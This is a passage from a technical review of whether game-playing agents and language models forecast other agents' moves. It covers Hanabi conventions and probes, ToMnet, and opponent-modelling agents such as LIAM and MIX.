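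More recent work has mostly examined other questions. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) studies recurrent agents that search for food and evade predators. It decodes past and future positions on the map from the agent's recurrent state, but accuracy falls to chance unless the agent is trained with an extra objective for predicting position. That objective concerns the agent's own movement, so the result is not evidence that the agent predicts the predators' movements. The closest recent probes of other agents' behaviour are the driving probes in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, which also target the car's own plan.

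*AgentGarten* (2026) uses hide-and-seek to test pretrained models. The players see only first-person images, act through short programs and store what they learn in written skill files. These files could therefore contain readable expectations about the opponent, but those may not match what the model computes when it acts.

In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested whether better play comes with better predictions. They reduced hide-and-seek to a game with two actions. The seeker wins a round if both players choose the same action, and the hider wins if they choose different ones. Language models played 50 rounds at a time against programs whose exact action probabilities the researchers knew.

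Before fine-tuning, the model Qwen2.5-7B averaged −13.5 points per match as seeker and −14.4 as hider against an adaptive opponent. Fine-tuning on good moves raised these averages to +2.3 and −1.2. Another version, which also learned to write down the opponent's likely strategy and next action, improved in both roles too. But its probabilities for the opponent's next action had a mean squared error of 0.131, compared with 0.052 for always answering 50%. A seeker can play well despite poor forecasts because it should make the same choice whether its opponent has a 51% or a 99% chance of choosing an action.

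In another test, the larger model GPT-5.4 first estimated what its opponent expected it to do. When the researchers replaced this estimate with the correct value, the model chose the best action in 96.3% of decisions, up from 66.7%. The model was much better at using information about its opponent than at inferring it from past rounds. Xie and colleagues examined the models' answers, not their activations, so a probe might still find a better forecast inside the network than the model reports.

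## Predicting a partner's next move in Hanabi

The Hanabi deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team builds a stack for each colour, from 1 up to 5, and earns a point for every card it adds, so a perfect score is 25. In a two-player game, each player holds five cards and sees the partner's hand but not their own.

On each turn, a player plays a card, discards a card or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in a partner's hand. Each hint uses up one of eight tokens, and discarding a card recovers one. If a player plays a card that does not fit its stack, the team loses one of its three lives, and a team that loses all three scores zero.

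Bard and colleagues calculate that a team aiming for a perfect score can give at most 29 hints, and it usually takes two hints to identify a card completely. Players therefore rely on conventions, shared habits that give a move meaning beyond its literal content. Under one common convention, a colour hint means "play this card".

### What a hint is worth

Suppose that the red stack is empty and agent B holds a red 1. If agent A hints "red", B learns only that the card is red, and just three of the ten red cards are 1s. If B plays colour-hinted cards, the team scores a point. If B waits for more information, A has spent a token and gained little. Now suppose the card is a red 4 that A wants B to keep. If B plays colour-hinted cards, the same hint costs the team a life. The value of a hint therefore depends on B's response:

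value of a hint = sum over B's possible moves of P(move | hint) × (expected score after that move).

Human players also use a move called the finesse, which relies on predicting two people. In an example from Bard and colleagues, A moves first, then B, then C. The white stack is ready for its 2, the red stack is empty, and C holds a red 2. A tells C that this card is a 2. C will probably assume it is the white 2 and play it, which would lose the team a life. B can see C's card and wonders why A would give such a bad hint. The best explanation is that B holds the red 1, probably as the newest card, so B plays that card. C can then play the red 2, so A has used one hint token to get two cards played.

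Some hand-written programs explicitly predict a partner's moves. FireFlower, which Bard and colleagues tested, assigns probabilities to its partner's possible responses before choosing a move. *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents* (Walton-Rivers, Williams and colleagues, 2017) found that a search program played significantly better once it had a model of its partners.

A trained network may not need to predict its partner's response. Many Hanabi agents learn to estimate the expected final score after each move. This score is the left side of the formula, and training can fit it directly to the results of past games. The network can then give good hints because similar hints led to high scores, even if its hidden state contains nothing about the partner's response.

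### How partners respond in trained pairs

Bard and colleagues tabulated how often each move followed each other move in several trained pairs. They studied Rainbow agents, which have no memory and see only the current observation, including the last move, and ACHA agents, which have a recurrent network.

In one Rainbow pair, a player who had just received a hint about 1s played its newest card 54% of the time, compared with 17% of moves overall. In one ACHA pair, a colour hint led the partner to discard its fourth card between 37% and 45% of the time, depending on the colour, compared with 10% overall. A different ACHA agent used colour hints to show which card its partner could play.

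These tables describe what the partner does, not what the hinting agent expects, but they provide a useful baseline. Anyone who knows the last move can look up the most common response, so a probe on the agent's hidden state should predict the partner's move better than the table does.

The tables also suggest why ACHA agents from separate training runs play so badly together. The ten best two-player agents scored at least 20 points with copies of themselves but far lower with each other, in some cases almost zero. If an agent gives a colour hint to mean "discard your fourth card" and its partner takes it to mean "play the hinted card", the team may lose a life. Rainbow agents learned nearly identical strategies in every run, so pairing two of them would be a poor test of how well an agent plays with an unfamiliar partner.

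*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) changes self-play to discourage arbitrary conventions. Hanabi's colours are interchangeable, so an agent that uses red hints for one purpose and blue hints for another could just as well have done the opposite. Other-Play takes a list of such symmetries and trains agents to avoid conventions that depend on them. Its agents scored higher with human partners than ordinary self-play agents did. But *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein et al., 2021) showed that several incompatible policies can be equally good by Other-Play's standard, and that the method does not reliably choose the same one.

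### Beliefs about cards

Much of the work on what Hanabi agents infer concerns hidden cards. A player can learn about its own cards from a partner's move by using Bayes' rule:

P(my cards | partner's move) ∝ P(partner's move | my cards) × P(my cards).

Suppose a card has a 30% chance of being playable, and the partner gives a colour hint to 90% of playable cards and 10% of others. After a colour hint, the chance that the card is playable rises to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%.

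This calculation applies a model of the partner's policy to a move the partner has already made, so a probe that decodes "my card is playable" would not show that the agent predicts what its partner will do next.

*Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) improved this kind of inference during training. Agents in training sometimes move at random to explore, which makes their moves less informative. The Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) therefore also shows each agent the move its teammate's network rated highest, even if the teammate made a random move. This extra input covers the teammate's last turn and does not predict its next move.

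SAD has an optional extra objective that trains the network to predict whether each of the agent's own cards is playable, discardable or unknown. The table shows average scores for the best of 13 training runs, with the share of perfect games in brackets.

| Players | SAD | SAD with the card objective |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.01 (52.4%) | 24.08 (56.1%) |
| 3 | 23.93 (48.1%) | 23.81 (49.7%) |
| 4 | 23.81 (41.5%) | 23.47 (33.9%) |
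| 5 | 23.01 (13.9%) | 22.25 (7.3%) |

Training the agent to predict its own cards improved play with two players but lowered the average score with three or more, so this training doesn't always make an agent a better partner. Because the agent is trained directly to predict those cards, its knowledge of them isn't emergent.

In *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi*, Fuchs, Chadwick and colleagues (2021) used a formula to estimate the probabilities of an agent's own cards and the probabilities that its partner would assign to the partner's cards. They gave both estimates to the network as inputs and rewarded the agent for hints that moved the partner's estimated beliefs closer to the truth.

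With two players, these agents averaged 21.43 points, compared with 20.64 for Rainbow. With five players, the averages were 18.49 and 15.26. A version that received only the estimates for its own cards did about as well, averaging 21.55 and 18.87. Without the reward for informative hints, the added beliefs did not improve on Rainbow.

The partner's beliefs are closer to a forecast of their next move than the agent's own cards are, because a partner who thinks a card is playable will often play it. But two partners with the same beliefs can act differently if one takes more risks. The network also receives these beliefs as inputs, so it does not have to infer them.

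In *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), a separate network is trained on the true cards to predict the player's own hand, card by card. The method uses this network to train a series of agents. The level 1 agent learns to interpret past moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, so the moves carry almost no meaning beyond their literal content. The level 2 agent interprets them as if a level 1 agent had made them, and so on.

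At every level, such an agent trains on the assumption that future moves will follow the policy it is currently learning. A level 1 agent could therefore predict its partner's next move quite well while inferring almost nothing about its own cards from the partner's last move. A researcher who probed it only for its own cards would miss this ability.

### Conventions measured from play alone

*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) measures conventions without looking inside the agent. For every card a player plays, it calculates the probability that the play will fail, using only the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. In one example, hints have narrowed a card down to red or blue and ranks 2 to 5. The red stack is at 1 and the blue at 3. Of the eight unseen cards that match the hints, three are playable, so the literal failure probability is 5/8.

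The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate. It was 1.6 percentage points for level 1 Off-Belief agents and rose at every level, reaching 21.7 points at level 5. Level 1 agents from separate training runs had a gap of 1.2 points when they played together, so they also used almost no conventions. Pairs of human players from an online community that teaches its conventions had a gap of 26.2 points.

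*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) traced 75% of the level 5 gap to cards played immediately after a colour hint. According to the literal calculation, 41.1% of these plays should have failed, but only 0.8% did. For level 1 agents, the gap in the same situation was one point. Much of what the higher-level agents learned was therefore the convention that a colour hint means "play".

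A positive gap shows that the hinter's choices depended on the hidden cards in ways that the literal content did not reveal. It doesn't show that the hinter predicted the partner's response, because an agent that simply hints playable cards would also produce a gap. But the gap can help a researcher choose which moments to probe. Right after a colour hint, the literal information often favours waiting while the convention favours playing, so the partner's move shows which it followed.

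Fukushima and Puphal also prevented both level 5 players from playing a card immediately after a colour hint. The average score fell by 2.03 points, from 24.10 to 22.07, and many of the blocked plays happened a turn later. When they banned players from playing any card known only by its colour, the score fell by 5.77 points.

These changes affected the available moves but not the hidden state, so they do not test whether the hinting agent used a forecast. They do matter when choosing a decoding target. If a partner plays the hinted card one turn late, the label "plays it next" is wrong but "plays it within two turns" is right. Researchers should use both labels, because otherwise a change in timing could look like a change in the hint's meaning.

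### When the partner is a copy

In self-play, agent A can predict agent B by using its own policy, because B has the same one. It would estimate what B sees and calculate what it would do in B's place:

P(B's move) = sum over v of P(v | A's history) × π(B's move | v).

Here, v is one possible version of what B sees. In two-player Hanabi, A knows most of v, because both players can see the stacks, the discards and the hints, and A knows that B cannot see B's own cards. A has to guess only its own hand, which B can see, so A's beliefs about that hand affect its prediction of B's move. For example, if A may be about to discard an important card, B might give a hint to save it instead of playing a card.

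In self-play, A and B share a policy, so A can predict B's move very well by applying its own policy to B's position. Because of this shared-policy confound, a probe that predicts B's move from A's hidden state might be reading A's own policy rather than anything A has learned about B specifically.

SmartBot, another hand-written program in Bard and colleagues' study, tracks what its partners know by assuming that they follow its own rules. If they don't, it can conclude that one of its cards has no possible value. When Bard and colleagues paired it with ACHA agents, SmartBot always crashed, because ACHA made moves that SmartBot assumed no player would ever make.

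Even more simply, A could store a fixed convention, such as "after a colour hint, the partner plays", and never consider what B sees. HatBot, a program for five players, deliberately uses such a convention. Each hint encodes a recommended move for every other player, who can decode it from the hands they see. HatBot assumes its partners know the code, so it doesn't have to predict whether they will follow the recommendation.

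An agent with memory could also track how this particular partner has responded to earlier hints. These three accounts predict different probe results:

| What A's hidden state contains | In self-play | With a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed convention | The probe is right when B follows the usual rule and wrong on most exceptions | It keeps predicting the usual response |
| A's own policy applied to B's view | The probe also predicts many of the exceptions | It predicts what A would do in the stranger's place |
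| A record of this partner's responses | The probe may do no better, because every partner is the same | It starts with the usual response and adjusts |

The exceptions in self-play can distinguish the first two accounts. Suppose A hints "red" to save a card that B already knows is a 4. The red stack is only at 1, so B will not play the card. If the probe predicts "play", it is probably reading a simple convention. If it predicts that B will keep the card, A's hidden state contains information about what B knows. A baseline probe given the same public information could also learn this exception, so the researcher should include one.

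When A plays with a stranger, the researcher can feed the stranger's actual view to A's policy and record the move A would have made in the stranger's place. The turns where the two moves differ are the most useful. If the probe predicts A's move on those turns, it is detecting A's own policy or a convention that both agents would follow in self-play. If it predicts the stranger's move, A's hidden state may contain information about that partner.

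### A stranger who rarely plays the hinted card

In a hypothetical self-play experiment, partners play the hinted card after 90% of colour hints, so a probe that always predicts "play" is right 90% of the time. With a stranger who does so after only 20% of colour hints, the probe's accuracy falls to 20%.

A fixed convention would keep producing this poor score throughout the game. An agent that tracks its partner should recover. Suppose that A has learned during training that 10% of partners are of the 20% kind and the rest are of the 90% kind. A partner of the 20% kind leaves a hinted card unplayed 80% of the time, compared with 10% for the other kind. Each unplayed card therefore multiplies the odds that this is a 20% partner by eight:

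| Colour hints so far, all left unplayed | Chance that the partner is of the 20% kind | Forecast that it will play the next hinted card |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 83% |
| 1 | 47% | 57% |
| 2 | 88% | 29% |
| 3 | 98% | 21% |

After two unplayed cards, "does not play" is the better prediction. A probe that decodes this prediction would then be right 80% of the time with this stranger, the best possible score if nothing else distinguishes the hints.

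An agent trained only in self-play has never played with a partner of the 20% kind. In effect, it gives that kind a probability of zero, which stays zero however many times it is multiplied by eight. A failure to recover would therefore show that this training did not produce partner tracking, but the network might still be able to learn it from more varied partners.

The probe's training data can also prevent recovery. A probe fitted only to self-play games may learn to output "play" and ignore whatever the hidden state contains about the partner. Researchers should fit the probe to games with several kinds of partner and test it on partners it has never seen. Even then, they should compare any apparent recovery with a baseline that predicts the partner's move from the number of hinted cards the partner has left unplayed. That baseline would also improve during the game, and the hidden state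 might contain only that count.

A probe could recover a partner's habit even from a memoryless agent such as Rainbow, because Hanabi agents normally see which cards earlier hints pointed out, including any the partner has left unplayed. Scoring only the first response to each new hint would remove cases where the probe predicts that the partner will keep holding the same card, but the unplayed cards would still reveal the habit. A probe on the current observation is therefore an essential baseline.

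Bad conventions may also end a game before the agent has seen enough responses. Bard and colleagues recommend letting an agent watch its new teammates play ten games with each other before it joins them. The ACHA and Rainbow agents they tested did not use such games. Their poor scores with unfamiliar teammates therefore show that their conventions clashed, but not whether another agent could have adapted.

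Human players may have a similar problem. Fukushima and colleagues compared games people played with one of three AI partners. Two of the AIs reasoned about the intended response when choosing hints, and the third, called Outer, did not. With all three partners, the cards people played had an average literal failure probability of 38% to 41%, but the actual failure rate ranged from 14.4% to 34.4%, and the convention gap was smallest with Outer. One possible explanation is that people treated Outer's hints as if they carried the usual meaning. However, the median participant played only two games, which left little time to adjust.

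### The missing probe study

No published study seems to have trained a probe on a Hanabi agent's hidden state to predict its partner's next move. Recent papers study conventions and partners in other ways. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) steers one agent towards a chosen convention, such as giving hints to protect 5s from being discarded. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) tests an agent with partners it did not meet in training. *LLM-Hanabi* (2025) uses written answers rather than probes, asking language models how they think the player receiving a hint will interpret it.

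A first study could use the existing Off-Belief and SAD agents. SAD's recurrent network updates on every turn, including the partner's turns, so the researcher can record A's hidden state just before A gives a hint and again just after it, before B responds. The first state could contain the forecast that guides A's choice of hint, while the second could contain a forecast made too late to affect that choice.

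Before A gives a hint, the researcher should control for A's plan by comparing the probe's predictions only among turns on which A goes on to give the same type of hint. Once A has given the hint, it is part of A's observation, so the simplest baseline is the table of usual responses to hints.

The two-player game has 20 possible moves, many of them rare, so a useful first target would have four classes: B plays the hinted card, plays another card, discards, or gives a hint. The researcher would train the probe on whole games from several pairings and test it on new partners. The baselines would predict B's move from the response table, from the observation history, or by applying A's own policy to B's view.

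Fukushima and Puphal's blocking method is an easy way to create an unfamiliar partner. In one experiment, they prevented only one of two level 5 players from responding immediately to colour hints, which lowered the score by 0.92 points. The blocked player otherwise followed the same policy as its partner. A probe on the unblocked player's hidden state could measure whether that player's predicted probability of an immediate play falls as the blocked player repeatedly delays.

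The finesse would be harder to probe for, because A has to predict how one player will respond to another player's expected mistake. These agents would provide few two-player examples of anything similar. In human games, 2.64% of plays came immediately after a colour hint about a different card, compared with 0.28% for level 5 agents. When people used such a hint to get a partner to play an unhinted card, the play had a 69.6% chance of failing based on the hints' literal information alone, but only 5.7% of these plays failed. Studying this kind of prediction would probably require agents that had learned from human games, but Fukushima and Puphal found that even copies trained on human play lost the conventions specific to people.

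## Networks trained to predict other agents

If a probe cannot decode a partner's next move, the agent may not be anticipating that move, or the agent's observations may not contain enough information to predict it. A network trained only to predict other agents, such as ToMnet, helps distinguish these cases. Rabinowitz and colleagues named ToMnet after "theory of mind", the human ability to represent other people's desires, beliefs and intentions.

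### How ToMnet makes a prediction

ToMnet observes one agent at a time in an 11-by-11 gridworld with walls and a few objects. The agent can step in four directions or stay put, and it consumes an object by stepping onto it. ToMnet's input includes the whole grid and all of the agent's actions, but not the agent's rewards, policy or any identifying label.

Three networks process this input in order:

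1. The character network turns each of the agent's past episodes into a short vector and adds the vectors up: e_char = Σ_j f(past episode j). This sum, the character embedding, summarises how the agent usually behaves.
2. The mental-state network summarises the current episode: e_mental = g(current episode up to step t − 1, e_char).
3. The prediction network receives the current state and both embeddings. It outputs a probability for each possible next action, the probability that the agent will consume each object before the episode ends, and a map of where the agent will spend its time.

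The map is called a successor representation. Its true value for square s is

SR_γ(s) = (1/Z) Σ_k γ^k · [1 if the agent is on s at step t + k, otherwise 0],

where Z makes the values of all squares add up to 1. ToMnet predicts three such maps, with γ set to 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. At 0.5 the map mostly covers the next few steps, while at 0.99 it covers the rest of the episode.

Training adjusts all three networks together to minimise

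−log π̂(a_t) − Σ_m log p(c_m) − Σ_γ Σ_s SR_γ(s) log ŜR_γ(s).

Here, π̂(a_t) is the probability that ToMnet assigned to the action the agent took, p(c_m) is the probability it assigned to the actual outcome for object m (consumed or not), and ŜR is the predicted map. All three terms concern what the agent will do, unlike most probe labels in the Capture the Flag and hide-and-seek studies.

ToMnet is trained on many agents and then tested on new ones. Its weights come to store the features that the agents share, while information specific to a particular agent has to go into the embeddings.

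### Random and goal-seeking agents

The simplest agents ignored their surroundings and chose among five actions with fixed probabilities, drawn for each agent from a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. With α = 0.01, nearly every agent repeated a single action, while with α = 3 most agents mixed all five. ToMnet received between zero and ten single actions from an agent's past and had to predict its first action in a new grid.

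This problem has a known best answer. If the agent has taken action a in n of N observed steps, the Bayes-optimal probability that it takes a next is

(n + α) / (N + 5α).

After one observed step to the left, the formula gives a 96% probability of another step left if α = 0.01, but only 25% if α = 3. ToMnet learned to approximate these optimal predictions, and it predicted new agents from its training population better than agents from other populations. When trained on a mixture of both kinds of agent, it also learned to infer which kind it was observing. Rabinowitz and colleagues don't find this surprising, because networks trained on many related inference problems are known to learn such solutions. The experiment is useful mainly as a check, because it is the only one in which the best possible prediction is known exactly.

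The next agents pursued goals in grids containing four objects. Each agent strongly preferred one object and planned optimal routes. After observing a single past episode, ToMnet made predictions that qualitatively matched the agent's behaviour in a new grid. In a harder version, it received only isolated steps from up to ten past episodes, and its predictions improved as it saw more steps. Its next-action predictions beat chance even with no past steps, because all these agents move out of corners and take the only object they can reach.

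The researchers then gave 20% of the agents such a large penalty for moving that they generally went for the nearest object. If an agent had walked a long way to the orange object in its one past episode, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the orange object from anywhere in the new grid. If the agent had taken a nearby green object, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would take whatever was close. Taking a nearby green object is consistent with either a preference for green or a large movement penalty, so ToMnet was right not to predict that the agent would seek green from anywhere.

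### Predicting trained agents

The remaining experiments used agents that had learned by reinforcement learning. They earned the most reward by first reaching a subgoal and then consuming their preferred object. There were three kinds:

- Blind agents received only their own last action and reward, but had a recurrent memory.
- Sighted agents without memory saw the 5-by-5 area around them.
- Sighted agents with memory saw the same area and had a recurrent network.

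ToMnet was trained on 120 agents and tested on another 120. Each set came from only 30 separately trained networks, each used four times with the object types relabelled, which changed its preferred object. The test networks came from new random seeds, so they were new agents of the same kind.

The table gives the losses on the test agents (lower is better). For the last row, the researchers shuffled the character embeddings among agents, so the trained ToMnet had to predict one agent's behavior from another's embedding.

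| What the prediction network receives | Next action | Objects consumed | Future locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state only | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
| State and mental-state embedding | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| State and character embedding | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| State and both embeddings | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |
| Both, with character embeddings shuffled | 1.69 | 0.78 | 3.19 |

Giving all five actions the same probability would produce an action loss of 1.61. A loss of 0.73 means that ToMnet typically gave about 48% to the action the agent took, compared with 33% when it received only the current state. Seeing the agent's history therefore reduces the loss by about 0.56 bits per action. With the shuffled embeddings, the predictions were worse than giving all five actions equal probability, so the prediction network relies heavily on the character embedding.

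### What the character embedding encodes

For the goal-seeking agents, the character embedding had only two dimensions, and plotting it showed which object each agent preferred. This was true even when ToMnet was trained only to predict the next action. Preferences were useful for predicting actions, so ToMnet learned to represent them without preference labels.

Representing the trained agents required an embedding of eight numbers, and the researchers at first had difficulty seeing any structure in it. After they added a penalty on the amount of information in the embeddings, two of the eight dimensions encoded which of the three kinds an agent belonged to, two encoded its preferred object, and the other four went unused. The embedding did not encode a preferred object for blind agents, whose behaviour does not reveal a preference.

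The embedding also split the sighted agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about. One group explored by following walls clockwise and the other anticlockwise. In a later experiment with agents that had different fields of view, the embedding encoded each agent's field of view and preferred object, but barely separated agents with 7-by-7 and 9-by-9 views, which behave similarly.

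ToMnet's character embedding encodes lasting traits, so a probe on it would find the agent's type and goal. The forecast of the next action forms only in the prediction network, which combines the embedding with the current state.

### Objects that move out of sight

Psychologists use the Sally-Anne test to find out whether children understand false beliefs. The child watches someone leave an object in one place, sees it moved while that person isn't looking, and then has to say where the person thinks it is. Infants and apes cannot answer that question, so experimenters measure where they expect the person to go. Rabinowitz and colleagues adapted this measure of expectation to ToMnet.

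In their gridworld, there was a 10% chance that the four objects would trade places at random when the agent reached the subgoal. An agent noticed only if the objects were in its field of view. In the hand-built test, an agent with a 5-by-5 view passed its preferred blue object and continued to the subgoal, where a swap either happened or did not. The researchers lengthened the path in some versions so that the blue object's old location was out of view. They measured how much the swap reduced the agent's probability of turning back:

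reduction = [P(turn back | no swap) − P(turn back | swap)] / P(turn back | no swap).

When the old location was at most two squares away, the agent saw the swap and its probability of turning back dropped sharply. When the location was farther away, the probability stayed the same because the swap didn't appear in the agent's input. ToMnet's predictions followed the same pattern, even though its own input showed the objects' new locations in both cases.

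A predictor that ignores everything more than two squares from the agent could also pass this test, because it would predict no reaction to a distant swap. Two other results are harder to explain this way. When an unseen swap left an agent's next step unaffected, ToMnet correctly predicted that the agent would change course later. When trained on agents with different fields of view, it also adjusted its predictions to how far each agent could see, which it had to infer from past behaviour.

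ToMnet's boundary between seen and unseen changes was less sharp than the real one, so it somewhat overestimated how much distant swaps would affect an agent. The results were much the same when ToMnet trained without any swaps, so it did not need examples of agents walking to an object that had moved.

The test measures only how well ToMnet predicts behaviour. The network correctly predicts actions that depend on outdated information, but it could do so by linking an agent's route and field of view directly to its next steps, without representing where the agent believes the object is.

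### Predicting what agents would report

To study beliefs more directly, Rabinowitz and colleagues gave the agents an extra output. At every step, it gave the probability that each object was in each of the 121 squares, and the probability that the object was gone. The agents learned to report these probabilities as accurately as they could from what they had seen. After a swap it had not seen, an agent still reported the objects in their old locations.

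ToMnet then learned to predict the reports from the agents' behaviour alone, with the extra loss

−Σ_m Σ_s b_m(s) log b̂_m(s),

where b_m(s) is the probability that the agent's report gave to location s for object m, and b̂_m(s) is ToMnet's prediction of it. It captured the fact that agents with a narrow view are more likely to report false beliefs after a swap.

The agents' belief reports come from the same recurrent state as their policy but, as Rabinowitz and colleagues point out, have no causal effect on the policy. The reports resemble the output of a probe trained together with the agent, so ToMnet could predict them correctly without having found the beliefs behind the agent's actions. The method also requires agents that report their beliefs during training, which the researchers don't expect to scale to realistic settings.

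### ToMnet as a measure of predictability

ToMnet observes agents but does not play, and the agents it observed had no co-players, so its results do not show that players predict one another. Rabinowitz and colleagues left placing ToMnet inside a player to future work.

A network like ToMnet can be used to estimate the ceiling on a probe's score. Suppose that a predictor given only agent A's current observation has 1.2 bits of uncertainty about agent B's next step, and that a recurrent network trained on A's whole observation history reduces this to 0.8 bits. A probe that combines A's hidden state with the current observation and reaches 1.0 bits recovers half of the available gain. If the recurrent network had reached only 1.15 bits, there would be almost nothing to decode beyond the current observation, and a failed probe would be little evidence about what A represents.

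This comparison is fair only if the predictor receives exactly what A has received. ToMnet's own inputs contain too much information, because they include the whole grid and complete past episodes, which A cannot use if its memory resets between episodes. Training a second predictor on the full state is still useful, because if it does much better than the one limited to A's observations, A is missing information that matters for predicting B.

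The estimate can be too low, because a larger or better-trained predictor might do better. A's hidden state cannot hold more information about B's next action than A's history does, so if a probe beats the predictor on the same test episodes, the predictor is probably too weak or the probe's data contains a leak.

### Players with a built-in predictor

Other researchers have built predictors into game-playing agents. An early example is Relational Forward Models (Tacchetti et al., 2019), which use graph neural networks to predict agents' future actions or rewards from the global state of the game. Because players often can't observe the whole state, Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht developed LIAM, which needs the other agents' data only during training (*Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*).

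LIAM's recurrent encoder turns the player's own observations and past actions into an embedding z_t. A decoder then tries to reconstruct what the other agents observe and do at the same step. With H as the number of steps in the episode, the loss is

(1/H) Σ_t [(predicted observation − true observation)² − log P(true action | z_t)].

After training, the researchers discard the decoder. The policy receives the player's own observation and z_t, the embedding from which the decoder computed its prediction, but not the prediction itself. The encoder learns only from this loss, not from the reward.

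Three recent systems extend the idea. *ToMCAT* (Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio, 2025) puts a version of ToMnet into an agent that plays Overcooked with one teammate. The MIX system in *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* adds an encoder for the player's own future reward to the three described earlier. *SLICR* (Rafieioskouei, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) trains players against varied opponents and derives the players' reward from a logical formula that states the game's goal.

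| System | What the encoder learns to predict | How the result enters the policy |
|---|---|---|
| LIAM | The others' current observation and action | Embedding joined to the player's observation |
| ToMCAT | The teammate's next action, the signs of its reward weights, and its later locations and carried items | Embeddings guide a planner |
| MIX | The opponents' next action and current observation, the state one or two steps ahead, and the player's own reward over the next 2 to 10 steps | Weighted mix of four embeddings joined to the observation |
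| SLICR | The opponents' current observation and action, and their next L actions | Embedding joined to the player's history |

MIX learns its mixing weights together with the policy, so training can favour the encoder that helps most in a given game. Of the four, only SLICR explicitly predicts a sequence of future actions.

### What happened without the predictor

Papoudakis and colleagues compared LIAM with an agent that had a recurrent policy but no model of the other agents. LIAM generally earned more reward in their three games, and sometimes did about as well as a version whose encoder received the other agents' observations and actions during play. Memory alone is unlikely to explain LIAM's advantage, because the comparison agent's recurrent policy gave it a memory too.

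The ToMCAT results depend on whether the agent has information about its teammate in advance. The planner always generates future observations for both players, and the researchers trained separate versions with different extra inputs. One input is the agent's own profile, the list of reward weights that defines its role, such as cook or server. The table shows the average task reward per episode, where each soup served is worth 20.

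| Extra input to the planner | Four past episodes with this type of teammate | No past episodes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.9 | 10.6 |
| Task reward to aim for | 11.4 | 10.9 |
| Own profile | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Own profile and both embeddings | 23.5 | 12.5 |

Embeddings made from past episodes raised the reward by about nine points, well beyond the margins of error. When the agent had no past episodes and had to build the character embedding from the first 100 steps of the current one, the advantage disappeared. The average probability that ToMnet assigned to the teammate's true profile still rose to almost 0.89 during these episodes, so a fairly accurate estimate of the teammate was not enough to improve play. Sequeira and colleagues suggest that the planner performed poorly because it had trained only with embeddings made from four past episodes.

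The planner generates the teammate's future observations in every version, so it still makes some predictions about the teammate without the embeddings. The experiment therefore tests whether a summary of the teammate's character and recent behaviour improves a planner that already makes such predictions.

The embeddings were also unnecessary when both players used the same planner. In these pairings, a planner given only a target task reward scored 34.6, compared with 24.9 for one with the profile and both embeddings. With a reinforcement-learning teammate, the reward-only planner scored only 11.4. As with the landmark agents, matching players can coordinate well without working out what kind of partner they have.

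The MIX experiments come closer to separating the effect of the predictions from that of the extra network. In a predator-prey game, the researchers compared MIX with three other players:

- a feedforward policy with no opponent model
- the same policy with MIX's four prediction tasks as extra outputs, which do not feed into its actions
- a policy with one large recurrent encoder trained on all four tasks.

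Both alternatives with prediction tasks did better than the plain policy when the prey could see predators only at close range, but neither did when it could see all the predators. MIX did best in both versions, so its advantage cannot come only from having prediction tasks or a memory. Each policy that used only one of MIX's encoders did badly in at least one of four games. The encoder for the opponents' next actions generally performed poorly on its own but was highly competitive in a football game.

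SLICR's results are the most striking and the hardest to attribute to prediction. In one StarCraft battle against unfamiliar opponents, it won about 90% of the time, while LIAM rarely won. But SLICR also used its logic-based reward and a filter that excluded training experience against opponents that acted at random. Replacing that reward with an ordinary one lowered its win rate in the same battle by up to 35 percentage points.

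Rafieioskouei and colleagues also trained a version whose policy did not receive the opponent embedding. In a football exercise against familiar opponents, it scored 12 goals, compared with 47 for the full version. Some of that difference may come from size, since the version without the embedding had 334,000 parameters and the full version had 630,000. In the StarCraft battles, the two versions were nearly equal.

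### Why better play does not show that the policy uses the forecast

LIAM trains its encoder to produce embeddings from which a decoder can recover the co-player's action, so a probe that decodes this action from the embedding only shows that the training worked.

A probe can still find something new in such an encoder if the probe's label was not used in training. The MIX researchers fitted a linear probe to predict which opponent the player was facing, rather than the opponent's next action. The probe performed well above chance on the encoder for the player's own future reward, and better than the same probe on an untrained encoder in all three games tested. The training labels did not include the opponent's identity, so the encoder had picked up this information because it helped predict reward.

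The drop in performance after removing a prediction loss is also weaker evidence than it seems that the policy uses the prediction. In the corridor game, agent A might have a feedforward policy and an added recurrent encoder that learns to predict B's next step, which requires keeping track of B's recent positions. The policy might ignore the prediction and use only the record of those positions, for instance by waiting whenever B has been close for several steps. If a researcher removes the loss and retrains A, the encoder may no longer track B, and collisions would then increase, just as they would if the policy had relied on the prediction.

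A prediction loss can help even when the policy doesn't receive the predictions as input. In the predator-prey game, for example, adding four prediction outputs improved the feedforward policy under limited vision. Training on the prediction tasks changed the layers they shared with the policy. Those layers may have contained a forecast that the policy used, or just a clearer encoding of the predators' positions.

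The opposite mistake is also possible, because a retrained network can learn another way to do the same job. For example, a ToMnet trained without the character network had an action loss only 0.25 higher than the full version's, since the mental-state network could infer part of an agent's character from the current episode. But shuffling the character embeddings in the trained full version raised its loss by 0.96, which shows that it depended heavily on them.

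The MIX researchers examined trained players, using gradients to estimate each encoder's influence. Each encoder generally accounted for 10% to 45% of the encoders' combined influence. These shares would add up to 100% even if the policy hardly used the embedding.

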